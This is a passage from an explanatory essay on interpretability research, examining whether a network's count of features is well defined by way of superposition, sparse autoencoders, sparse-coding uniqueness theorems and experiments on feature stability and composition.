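# Is the number of features in a neural network well defined?

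## What a feature is, and what counting features would mean

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list that one layer produces for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one input is called an activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which define an arrow from the origin in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers, such as the text being in Arabic or a curve bending to the left. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often talk about how many features a network has, and some have guessed that the number is far above the tens of millions. Whether such a guess could be right or wrong depends on what a feature is and what it would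 take to count one.

The number of features matters most to enumerative safety, a plan to list every feature of a model, check each one for danger, and conclude that the model has no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Concluding that a feature is absent requires a complete list, and therefore some way to test whether the list is complete. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the plan is a good one if some of what a network computes can't be listed as features. Whether safety work needs the number at all is open to dispute.

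### Directions and superposition

Most of this work assumes that features correspond to directions, where a direction is an arrow of length one in the space of activation vectors. Each feature present in the input adds its direction, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activation vector. If "Arabic" has direction a and "question" has direction q, a token in an Arabic question might produce the vector 3a + 2q. A later layer can read a feature back by measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction.

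A feature can be read without picking up any others when the features' directions are all perpendicular (orthogonal), but a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps it. The interference can be low if most features are absent from most inputs.

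Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number h. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. The layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A reader with a ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, takes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both features are present, because they cancel. At p = 0.01 this reader recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear reader recovers half, however rare the features are. If the accuracy required for a feature to count lies between these two figures, h holds two features for the ReLU reader and none for the linear reader. The count therefore depends on the reader and the accuracy required, even when everything about the layer is known.

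Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. In a larger version, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of features learned can be read from the weights. The squared length of a feature's direction is near 1 if the network has learned the feature and near 0 if it has not, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the count. Elhage and colleagues call the superposed features the "ground truth" of this model, which seems fair, but the count is easy because they wrote the list of 400 candidates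 themselves. They also say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model comes with no list of candidate features, so researchers try to learn one from its activation vectors. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is called the dictionary, and its size, which the researcher chooses, is called the width. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, using 8 billion activation vectors. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the activation vector and n for the width, the paper's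 SAE works as follows.

Encoder: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The encoder multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights W, shifts the result by learned constants b and c, and sets negative values to zero. This produces n activations, most of them zero if training goes well. Each activation fᵢ belongs to one latent, a learned unit that also has a direction dᵢ and may or may not match a feature of the network. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to give the rebuilt vector x̂. The loss is the squared error between x̂ and the original vector, plus a sparsity penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ. Every dᵢ has length one, so the SAE cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The average number of latents active on one input is called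 L0.

As a two-dimensional example of this trade-off, let the dictionary hold three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and set b to zero. Let the rows of W be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with c = (0, 0, −2). For the activation vector (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and the ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5. An SAE with only d₁ and d₂ can also reconstruct this vector exactly, with activations 3 and 4, but its loss is 0.7. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error here, so that error alone cannot settle whether the layer has two features or three. The three-direction dictionary has a lower loss only because of the penalty, which a person chose to add.

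### Which definition of "feature" could support a count

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and were satisfied with none of them.

Under the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input. Counting features this way is useless because the count doesn't depend on what the network does. With only 20 possible inputs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, different yes-or-no properties for any network. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition treats "cat plus car" the same as "cat" and "car", though it doesn't look like a feature in the way that they do.

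Another option is to restrict features to properties that people can understand. But this excludes properties that should count, such as some chemical structure that no chemist has noticed but that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on. Counting is also difficult under this definition, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* illustrates with the example of dogs. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds, and whether a list that includes "greyhound" should also include "dog". The count would presumably also be higher when the person counting is more educated, because they would understand more properties.

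While writing, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Of the candidate definitions, only this one could support a count, because neurons are separate objects. But it works only if the list of properties with their own neuron stops changing as networks grow. If larger networks keep dividing old properties into finer ones, no size is sufficient. The existence of a final list of true features is a conjecture. Even with such a list, one would still have to find out which of its features a given network represents, because the list describes an imagined large network. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is "slightly circular" and advise against settling on any definition too early. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are really made of features or whether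 features are a convenient description after the fact, though they take the recurrence of similar latents across models as a sign that features are more than a convenience.

### Four numbers that go by the same name

People use "the number of features" to mean at least four different quantities: the number of directions that could fit in a layer, the width of a dictionary, the number of latents that ever fire, and the number of features the model has.

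The first is a question of geometry: how many directions fit in m dimensions if no two may overlap by more than ε? The overlap of two directions here is the absolute value of their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. Choosing directions at random gives a lower bound. If a coin flip sets each coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m, a standard inequality for sums of coin flips shows that a given pair overlaps by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²m/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair breaks the limit is below N²e^(−ε²m/2). This is at most 1 when N is at most e^(ε²m/4), so some set of that size obeys the limit. The number of directions that fit therefore grows exponentially with dimension, and doubling m squares the guaranteed number. That number also grows exponentially with ε², so it is very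 sensitive to the chosen tolerance.

For very small tolerances, the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives an upper limit on the number of directions. Among d vectors of length one in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. Together, the two limits give these figures for a layer of 512 dimensions.

| Overlap allowed | Directions that fit in 512 dimensions |
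|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 512 |
| 0.03 | at most 948 |
| 0.3 | at least 100,000 |
| 0.4 | at least 780 million |

These figures are upper limits on how many features a layer could hold under a given rule about overlap. A network may leave almost all of the available directions unused. Even when the directions fit, the network also has to recover features from sums of them. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A ReLU reader recovers any single feature exactly, but when all three are equally present, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the vector for no features. If one fixed linear map has to recover every combination of up to k active features, the dimension it needs grows nearly as k². A network also doesn't have to follow the rule about overlap. The opposed pairs in the toy models lie on the same line, with an overlap of 1,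 and the ReLU still makes them usable.

Researchers choose the width of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons of one unchanged network, and did most of their analysis on one with a width of 4,096.

The number of latents that ever fire is at least a measurement. It cannot exceed the width and is often lower, because some latents stop activating during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents, pointing them toward activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly, which let an SAE of the same width represent more features. So the number of live latents depends partly on how the SAE was trained and partly on how much text one runs through the model.

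People want to know how many features the model has, and none of these three quantities is that number. Inferring it from them requires further assumptions, for instance that each live latent matches one feature and that every feature has a latent.

### What "well defined" requires

A count is well defined if there is a rule for when two items are the same and the result does not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts. For example, if two latents point in nearly the same direction and fire on nearly the same texts, the rule must determine whether they are one feature or two.

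The rank of a matrix meets both. If each row of a matrix is one of a layer's activation vectors, the rank is the smallest number of directions that can be combined, in any positive or negative amounts, to produce every row. Two people who choose different axes will find different directions but the same rank. Real activations contain noise, so in practice one has to decide how small a contribution to ignore. Even then, as Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) point out in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, asking singular value decomposition, the standard method, for one more direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But rank cannot exceed the dimension of the layer, so if superposition is real and a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, rank cannot count them all.

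Clusters in a cloud of points are harder to count. Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11 and 100, and two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of steps no longer than some limit connects them. A limit of 0.5 gives five clusters, a limit of 2 gives three, and a limit of 20 gives two. None of these is the one true number. But the count is three for every limit from 1 up to just under 9, so a report of three clusters does describe something about the points. If the points were evenly spaced, there would be no such plateau between five clusters and one.

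Existing methods for finding features mostly resemble the second case. Hänni and colleagues describe a study of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, in which researchers split 256-dimensional activation vectors into 36 features after trying a range of numbers. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds vectors by addition only. Unlike singular value decomposition, this method does not guarantee that the features found when the number is set to 36 will reappear when it is set to 37. The SAE has the same problem with two parameters, width and λ, and outside toy settings there is no known list of features to guide the choice of either.

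A count can depend on a choice and still be well defined once the choice is stated. The population of London, for example, depends on where one draws the city's boundary. Similarly, we can define the number of features as the smallest number of units that can reconstruct the activation vectors, once we fix the allowed error, the number of units active at once, the kind of unit, and the data. Giving each activation vector its own direction always works, so for any finite set of data there is a smallest number of units that works.

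The three activation vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4) show how all four settings affect the count. Suppose the units are directions, only positive amounts of each are allowed, and reconstruction must be exact. With one unit active at a time, the count is three. With up to two active at a time, it is two, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be combined to give (3, 4). If only one can be active but an error of up to 1.2 is allowed, the two units (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are enough, because 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) is exactly 1.2 away from (0, 2). If (3, 4) is removed from the data, the count is two even with one unit active at a time and no error. If a whole plane can be one unit, the count is one.

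This least number is hard to find for a real network. Bricken and colleagues note that even when the dictionary is known, finding the exact sparsest sum for a given vector is computationally intractable. They also chose the SAE partly because it is weak, out of concern that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A trained SAE therefore gives only an upper bound on the count. If 4,096 live latents achieve the stated error at the stated sparsity, the count at those settings is at most 4,096, and a better dictionary might need fewer. Even when the count is definite, the list of features may not be. For example, if the three vectors above can use negative as well as positive amounts, with two units active at a time, the count is two, but any two directions that are not on the same line will work.

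## Conditions under which the number of features is fixed

The argument that a network has a true number of features assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one fixed set, called a dictionary. Theorems in sparse coding, the study of how to write data as sums of a few elements, give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary. Sparsity makes this possible, because without it many dictionaries can fit the same data, such as the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4). If a thousand points lie on three lines through the origin of a plane, and only one direction may be active at a time, then every dictionary that rebuilds the points must have a direction along each line. The smallest such dictionary has three directions, and only one set of three works.

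Even under these conditions, the directions have no natural order, and doubling a direction's length while halving its amounts leaves their product unchanged. Neither ambiguity affects the number of features, so mathematicians ask only that the directions be recovered up to order and scale.

### When a vector has only one sparse code

Suppose that we already know the dictionary and want the code of one activation vector, meaning the amount of each direction in it. A classical result gives a condition under which the code is unique. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. If a vector is a sum of k directions and

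k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other sum of k or fewer directions gives the same vector. For μ = 0.1, the right-hand side is ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, so the condition allows five active directions.

If two different codes with at most five active directions each gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave at most ten directions with non-zero amounts, and these directions, multiplied by their amounts, would add up to zero. Let c be the size of the largest amount. The other nine directions would have to cancel it, but each has an amount no larger than c and overlaps with the direction of the largest by at most 0.1, so together they can cancel at most 0.9c. Two such codes therefore can't give the same vector. With six active directions per code, the other eleven could cancel up to 1.1c, so this proof no longer works.

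The three directions at 120 degrees to one another have an overlap of 0.5, so the condition allows only one to be active. With two active, the code is ambiguous because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. An SAE cannot use negative coefficients, so it cannot represent this vector as −d₃, and the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary for an SAE. The condition is also hard to meet in practice. By the Welch bound, 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.041, so the condition allows at most 12 active directions, while researchers often train SAEs with dozens.

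In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) rely on a weaker requirement called the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active directions may give the same vector. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary satisfies this condition if the layer has at least 2k dimensions. A layer with 512 dimensions would then allow up to 256 active directions. But the condition guarantees only that the vectors differ, and they can be so close together that even slight noise hides the difference. The usual guarantees of accurate recovery require a dimension of at least some constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions.

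### When the data determine the dictionary

For a language model, nobody knows the dictionary, so both the directions and the codes have to be inferred from the data. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem for this harder problem in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer summarise it, the theorem applies to two dictionaries of m directions that both satisfy the spark condition and rebuild the same data exactly, with k directions active on each vector. The two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale if the data include at least k + 1 vectors for every possible set of k directions and neither code contains accidental alignments. Hillar and Sommer dropped the conditions on the second dictionary. They showed that, with enough suitably varied data, any m directions that rebuild the data with at most k active on each vector must be the original ones.

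When k = 2, for example, each pair of directions spans a plane containing the vectors that use that pair. If a plane contains enough varied vectors, a rival dictionary can cover them only by having a pair of directions in the same plane. The plane of directions a and b meets the plane of a and c only along a. A rival dictionary with the same planes therefore has the same lines of intersection, and these lines give the directions.

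These theorems assume an enormous amount of data. With 4,096 directions and five active at once, having k + 1 = 6 vectors for every possible set of five takes more than 57 quadrillion vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The amount in the theorems is sufficient but probably far more than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that much less seems to be enough in computer experiments. They also leave open whether a training method will find the unique dictionary. SAE training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, even though no small change would improve it.

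### Whether the number is a premise or a result

Both theorems assume the number of features, because they require the rival dictionary to have exactly m directions. They show that a dictionary of that size is unique, but leave open whether a larger or smaller one would work as well.

Garfinkle and Hillar remove part of this premise. They allow the rival dictionary any number of directions and show that it needs at least m, the true number, to rebuild the data up to a small error with at most k active. Under their assumptions, the true number is therefore the smallest that works for a given k. Their result also doesn't require every combination of directions to occur. In one of their constructions, 64 directions are arranged in an 8 × 8 grid, and the only sets that occur together are the eight rows and the eight columns. A rival dictionary with 70 directions must then contain at least 58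 of the originals, to within an error proportional to the noise. Each further direction in the rival lowers this guarantee by one, until it reaches zero at 128 directions. So one still has to assume an upper limit on the size of the dictionary.

The number of features active at once, k, is still assumed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let k vary too. They suppose that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms, and that every set of K atoms occurs together in endlessly varied proportions. They also require any alternative dictionary to keep different sparse codes a minimum distance apart. Under these assumptions, they prove that an exact dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them active on some input.

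This gives the count a plateau, like the one in the count of clusters on a line. With M = 4,096 and K = 5, the least number of directions is 4,096 whether we allow five, seven or nine to be active at once, and it can start to fall only at ten. If any number of directions may be active, in positive or negative amounts, 512 are enough for a 512-dimensional layer. A researcher whose guess for K was moderately wrong would still get the same number. I know of no better argument that the number could be a fact about the model rather than a by-product of the settings.

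Peng and colleagues say that their theorem assumes that atoms exist and does not prove it, and that one could take so strong a conclusion as evidence against this premise. The theorem also requires that every set of atoms occurs, which fails whenever one feature implies another. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both features, no input has "greyhound" without "dog". For such cases they prove a separate theorem, in which the data determine when each feature is active but not its exact direction. A trained SAE also never reconstructs real activation vectors exactly, so the plateau might be much less flat in practice.

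### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

If a fixed set of directions exists, we should be able to estimate its size without knowing the directions. A group of researchers tried this in 2022 by training SAEs of many widths. They expected two dictionaries to be most similar when both contained the true set, since incorrect dictionaries can differ from each other in many ways. For each direction in a smaller dictionary, they found the most similar direction in a larger one, and they averaged these similarities.

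The first test of the method used synthetic data built from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE recovered nearly all of them at widths from one to eight times the true number. The similarity between dictionaries peaked when the smaller one had the right width and the sparsity penalty was also right. Almost no dead latents appeared until the width exceeded 512, which gave a second clue to the true number. The number of directions in data of this kind was therefore measurable.

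The researchers then applied the same method to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, using dictionaries of up to 102,400 directions. The average similarity never rose above about 0.4 and had no clear peak. Even the largest dictionary had no dead latents. They took this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features, and warned that noise or too little training might explain the pattern instead. The test also lacked a control on data with no fixed set of directions, so it is hard to tell what result the method would give on such data.

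Too little data is a plausible explanation. The 2022 SAEs learned from about 15 million activation vectors. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with different amounts of data, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent of the reference after 5 million tokens. The share rose to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction error was close to that of the reference much earlier, so a low error doesn't show that the directions have settled. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs converge as their training data grows, but they assume that all the best solutions share the same directions, which is the point in dispute.

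Peng and colleagues used more data and got a much more favourable result. They used 90 million texts to train SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They counted a direction as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a counterpart whose cosine similarity to it (the dot product of the two directions, each scaled to length one) was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of width 4,096, 73% of the directions were persistent for one model and 69% for the other, or nearly 3,000 directions in each. Matching latents by when they fire, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%.

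They had predicted persistence from what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary too small for all the atoms should still recover the most common ones if the number of active latents is about right. But the theorem guarantees far less than 70%. For example, if the frequency of the atom of rank i falls as i^(−1.5), the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only as the cube root of the width. Widening the dictionary 32 times, from 4,096 to 131,072, would then raise the guarantee only about threefold. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

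The persistent directions are good evidence that SAEs find something in these models that does not depend on width, but they provide little evidence about the total number of features. A model with exactly a million atoms and a model with infinitely many rare features could both have a stable core of common features. To tell them apart, one would have to widen the dictionary until new features stopped appearing, and Peng and colleagues report no such point. They describe the true number as unknown and probably very large.

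### Retraining from another random seed

A simpler test keeps the width fixed and changes only the random seed from which training starts. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer language models with different seeds, matching each feature in one to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was an encouraging 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This test is lenient, since several features can match the same feature and the median doesn't show how weak the correlations are in the worst-matched half.

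In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter criterion for counting a latent as shared. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

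Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Together, the nine dictionaries therefore contained roughly 100,000 latents that occurred only once, about three times the width of a single dictionary. Many were easy to interpret. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had no close match in the SAE it was compared with. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model really uses.

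That conclusion is reasonable for SAEs as people train them, but a fixed set of features could exist even though runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose give a mathematical explanation for the disagreement, which is that the training loss has many local optima. They also found that longer training increased the overlap. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high agreement is achievable if researchers make it a goal. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and tuned the settings for agreement. The best type, in which a fixed number of latents is active on each input, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired directions. Paulo and Belrose had found this type less stable than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, so the choice of settings seems to matter a great deal.

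An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents recur across runs, and the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Similarity also differs greatly between common and rare features. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the latents that fired most often had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, while those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had 0.51. This makes it harder to establish a total, which depends on how many rare features there are.

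Some of the disagreement may come from groups of features that no method could separate by direction alone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested a set of 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost perfectly across seeds. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. Twenty directions in one plane violate the spark condition if two can be active together, because a combination of any two can equal a third. The data then determine the plane much better than the number 20. Features that vary continuously could cause a similar disagreement between runs.

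High agreement between training runs is also a poor guide to the number of features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests the stability of an SAE with 15 latents, trained on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Across five retrainings, an average of 93.3% of latents matched, but the model almost certainly has more than 15 features. A small dictionary can be reproducible because the strongest patterns in the data largely determine where a few directions go.

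SAE runs can also disagree when the true number of features is definite. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 known directions. The SAEs recovered nearly all the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because different runs used the surplus latents differently. In a smaller experiment with 16 directions and a matching number of latents, agreement reached 0.97 for the best type of SAE.

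Measuring agreement at many widths and looking for a peak well above the dimension of the layer would be more informative. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents that recurred only fell as the dictionary got wider. But they gave wide and narrow SAEs similar amounts of training, and wider ones probably need more, so the decline could come from the training as well as from the model.

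## How the sparsity penalty changes the count

The uniqueness theorems assume that the number of features active at once is known. Nobody knows this number for a language model, so researchers set it themselves, either directly or through λ. Their choice can change which dictionary is best, even for data so simple that we can list everything in them.

### Whether "blue square" is one feature or two

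*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes. Each input has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length one, all six directions are perpendicular, and the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE with six latents, one per direction, reconstructs all nine kinds of input exactly, with two latents active for each input. An SAE with nine latents, one per coloured shape, also reconstructs them exactly, with only one latent active for each input.

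The usual penalty is proportional to the total activation, known as the L1 norm. With six latents, a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, so the total is 2. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length one has length √2, so a single "blue square" latent reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. Neither SAE makes any error, so the nine-latent SAE has the lower loss for any positive λ small enough that latents fire at all. Counting its latents as features would therefore give nine, although we built the network from six.

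The encoder can do this, even though the "blue square" latent must be zero on a blue circle. Suppose the latent's encoder weights are √2 times the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, and its constant is −√2. A blue square then gives 2√2 − √2 = √2, the right activation. A blue circle gives √2 − √2 = 0, and a red triangle gives −√2, which the ReLU turns into zero.

An SAE can represent these inputs with four latents instead of six, still with at most two active. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, so the SAE can use the vector for a blue square as its decoder constant b and learn four latents, which change blue to red, blue to green, square to circle and square to triangle. A green triangle is then the constant plus two of these changes. The theorems exclude alternatives like this only if features occur in every combination and in varied strengths, and that condition fails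 here because no input is both red and blue.

If inputs have *a* attributes that take *m* values each, an SAE with one latent per value has *a* × *m* latents, and an SAE with one latent per combination of values has *mᵃ*. The number of latents can also fall between these two. For three attributes with ten values each, an SAE could combine two of the attributes and leave the third separate, which takes 100 + 10 = 110 latents.

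| Latents active on each input | Latents in the dictionary | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.73 |

With six such attributes, the choice is between 60 latents and a million, assuming each attribute has a fixed strength. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single direction can't reconstruct every mixture of the two, and a wide enough SAE can lower its loss further by learning separate latents for different proportions.

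When the number of latents is limited, combinations can also displace real features. Suppose a network has two common features and a rare one, all perpendicular and of strength 1, and the SAE has three latents. It could learn all three features, or use its third latent for the combination of the two common ones and omit the rare one. The combination reduces the loss by about 0.59λ each time the common features occur together. Omitting the rare feature adds a squared error of 1 each time it occurs but avoids a penalty of λ. At λ = 0.1, omitting the rare feature gives a lower loss if the common pair occurs more than about 15 times as often. At λ = 0.3, about four times as often is enough. The SAE has three live latents either way, but a stronger penalty can reduce the number of real features they cover from three to two.

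### Combinations or finer features

Wider dictionaries tend to contain more specific latents. Where a narrow SAE has one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, a wide one may have a latent for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network's true features are even more specific and that the broad latents summarise them. On this view, a wider dictionary gives a better count.

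In 2024 a critic of the conjecture argued that the narrow latents may be combinations of features, like "blue square". The network might have one feature for the word "the" and one for each branch of mathematics, while the SAE might learn a latent for each pairing of the two, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. The count would then rise with width because there are so many pairs to learn, and we would learn little about the network from the extra latents.

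This would also explain why related latents point in similar directions. Suppose "the", "topology" and "complex analysis" have perpendicular directions of length one. If the latent for "the" in topology is the sum of the first two, and the latent for "the" in complex analysis is the sum of the first and third, their cosine similarity is 0.5. But we would equally expect similar directions if the network had many fine features and stored related ones close together, so we can't use similarity between latents to decide between the two accounts.

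The critic proposed adding a second penalty on overlap between the latents' directions. If the true directions are nearly perpendicular, this penalty should discourage combinations with little loss in reconstruction. In a quick trial on a one-layer language model, with a dictionary of 8,192 latents, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 and raised L0 from about 17 to 18. These small changes show only that a dictionary with less overlap fits the data nearly as well. If some true features do overlap, the penalty would push the SAE away from them.

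One reader asked how a latent for a combination could avoid firing when only one part was present. The encoder's constants keep it from firing, as in the "blue square" calculation. Another reader doubted that the proposed penalty would catch combinations, because the encoder can separate "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B" using weights that overlap much less than expected. This is a good reason to apply the penalty to the decoder, where the direction for "A with B" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both A and B.

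A more basic objection was that the training loss is already well known to be imperfect. With unlimited latents, an SAE could give every possible input its own latent and achieve perfect reconstruction and sparsity without revealing anything about the structure of the data. This would take exponentially many latents, so the loss may still produce sensible dictionaries at practical widths, and splitting features too finely may do less harm than merging unrelated ones. That seems a fair defence of SAEs as tools, but it doesn't help with counting, which requires knowing which splits are real. Splitting features too finely can also cause problems in use. If an SAE learns a latent for deception in exams, its general "deception" latent may stop firing on exams, and anyone using the general latent as a detector would miss those cases.

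### Taking latents apart

If a latent is a combination, we should be able to rebuild its direction from the directions of its parts. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the meta-SAE to rebuild those 49,152 directions from 2,304 latents of its own (meta-latents), using about four for each direction.

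The decompositions often make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, more oddly, Californian cities. To check the decompositions on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues had a language model write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. They showed it the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

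This test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents from the same SAE. "Scientist, German, famous" is enough to choose a latent for Einstein over one for rugby. Choosing it over one for Max Planck would be a better test of whether the parts fully describe the latent.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions. Very roughly, if each direction has length one, the meta-latents account for a component of length 0.74 and leave a perpendicular component of length 0.67. For a pure combination such as "blue square", nothing would be left over. The remaining 45% might be noise in the original directions or a failure of the meta-SAE, which had only 49,152 training examples. It might also be the part of "Einstein" that is specific to Einstein. In that case, the network has an Einstein feature that lies near its features for science and Germany, and a count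 that replaced it with its parts would be too low.

The 55% figure also comes from a single setting. It would rise with more meta-latents active per direction, and because GPT-2 Small's layers have 768 dimensions, 768 linearly independent directions could reconstruct any direction in that space exactly. So whether a latent counts as a combination depends on the same trade-off between error and sparsity as the number of latents does.

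Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. They take this as evidence that wide SAEs build their latents out of the latents of narrow ones. But the two would also resemble each other if the network had many fine features in tight clusters, because a narrow SAE and a meta-SAE would both tend to find the centres of the clusters. The better evidence for combinations is that the parts of "Einstein" belong to unrelated families. A fine feature in a single cluster would have one broad parent, so it is hard to see why "Einstein" would have both words beginning with E and German things as parents unless the SAE had combined them.

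Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and are unsure whether such a list exists. They studied SAEs on two language models, but not the very largest SAEs. A follow-up, *MetaSAEs* (2026), trains an SAE with 20,480 latents together with a meta-SAE with 1,800, and penalises latents that decompose easily. If e is the meta-SAE's squared error on a latent's direction, the penalty for that latent is exp(−e/σ²), which is 1 when the meta-SAE rebuilds the latent perfectly, 0.37 when e equals σ², and 0.05 when e is three times σ². This should reduce the number of latents that are combinations of others. But the researcher has to choose σ² and the penalty's weight, and both choices affect which latents count as indivisible.

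### Whether one level of sparsity is correct

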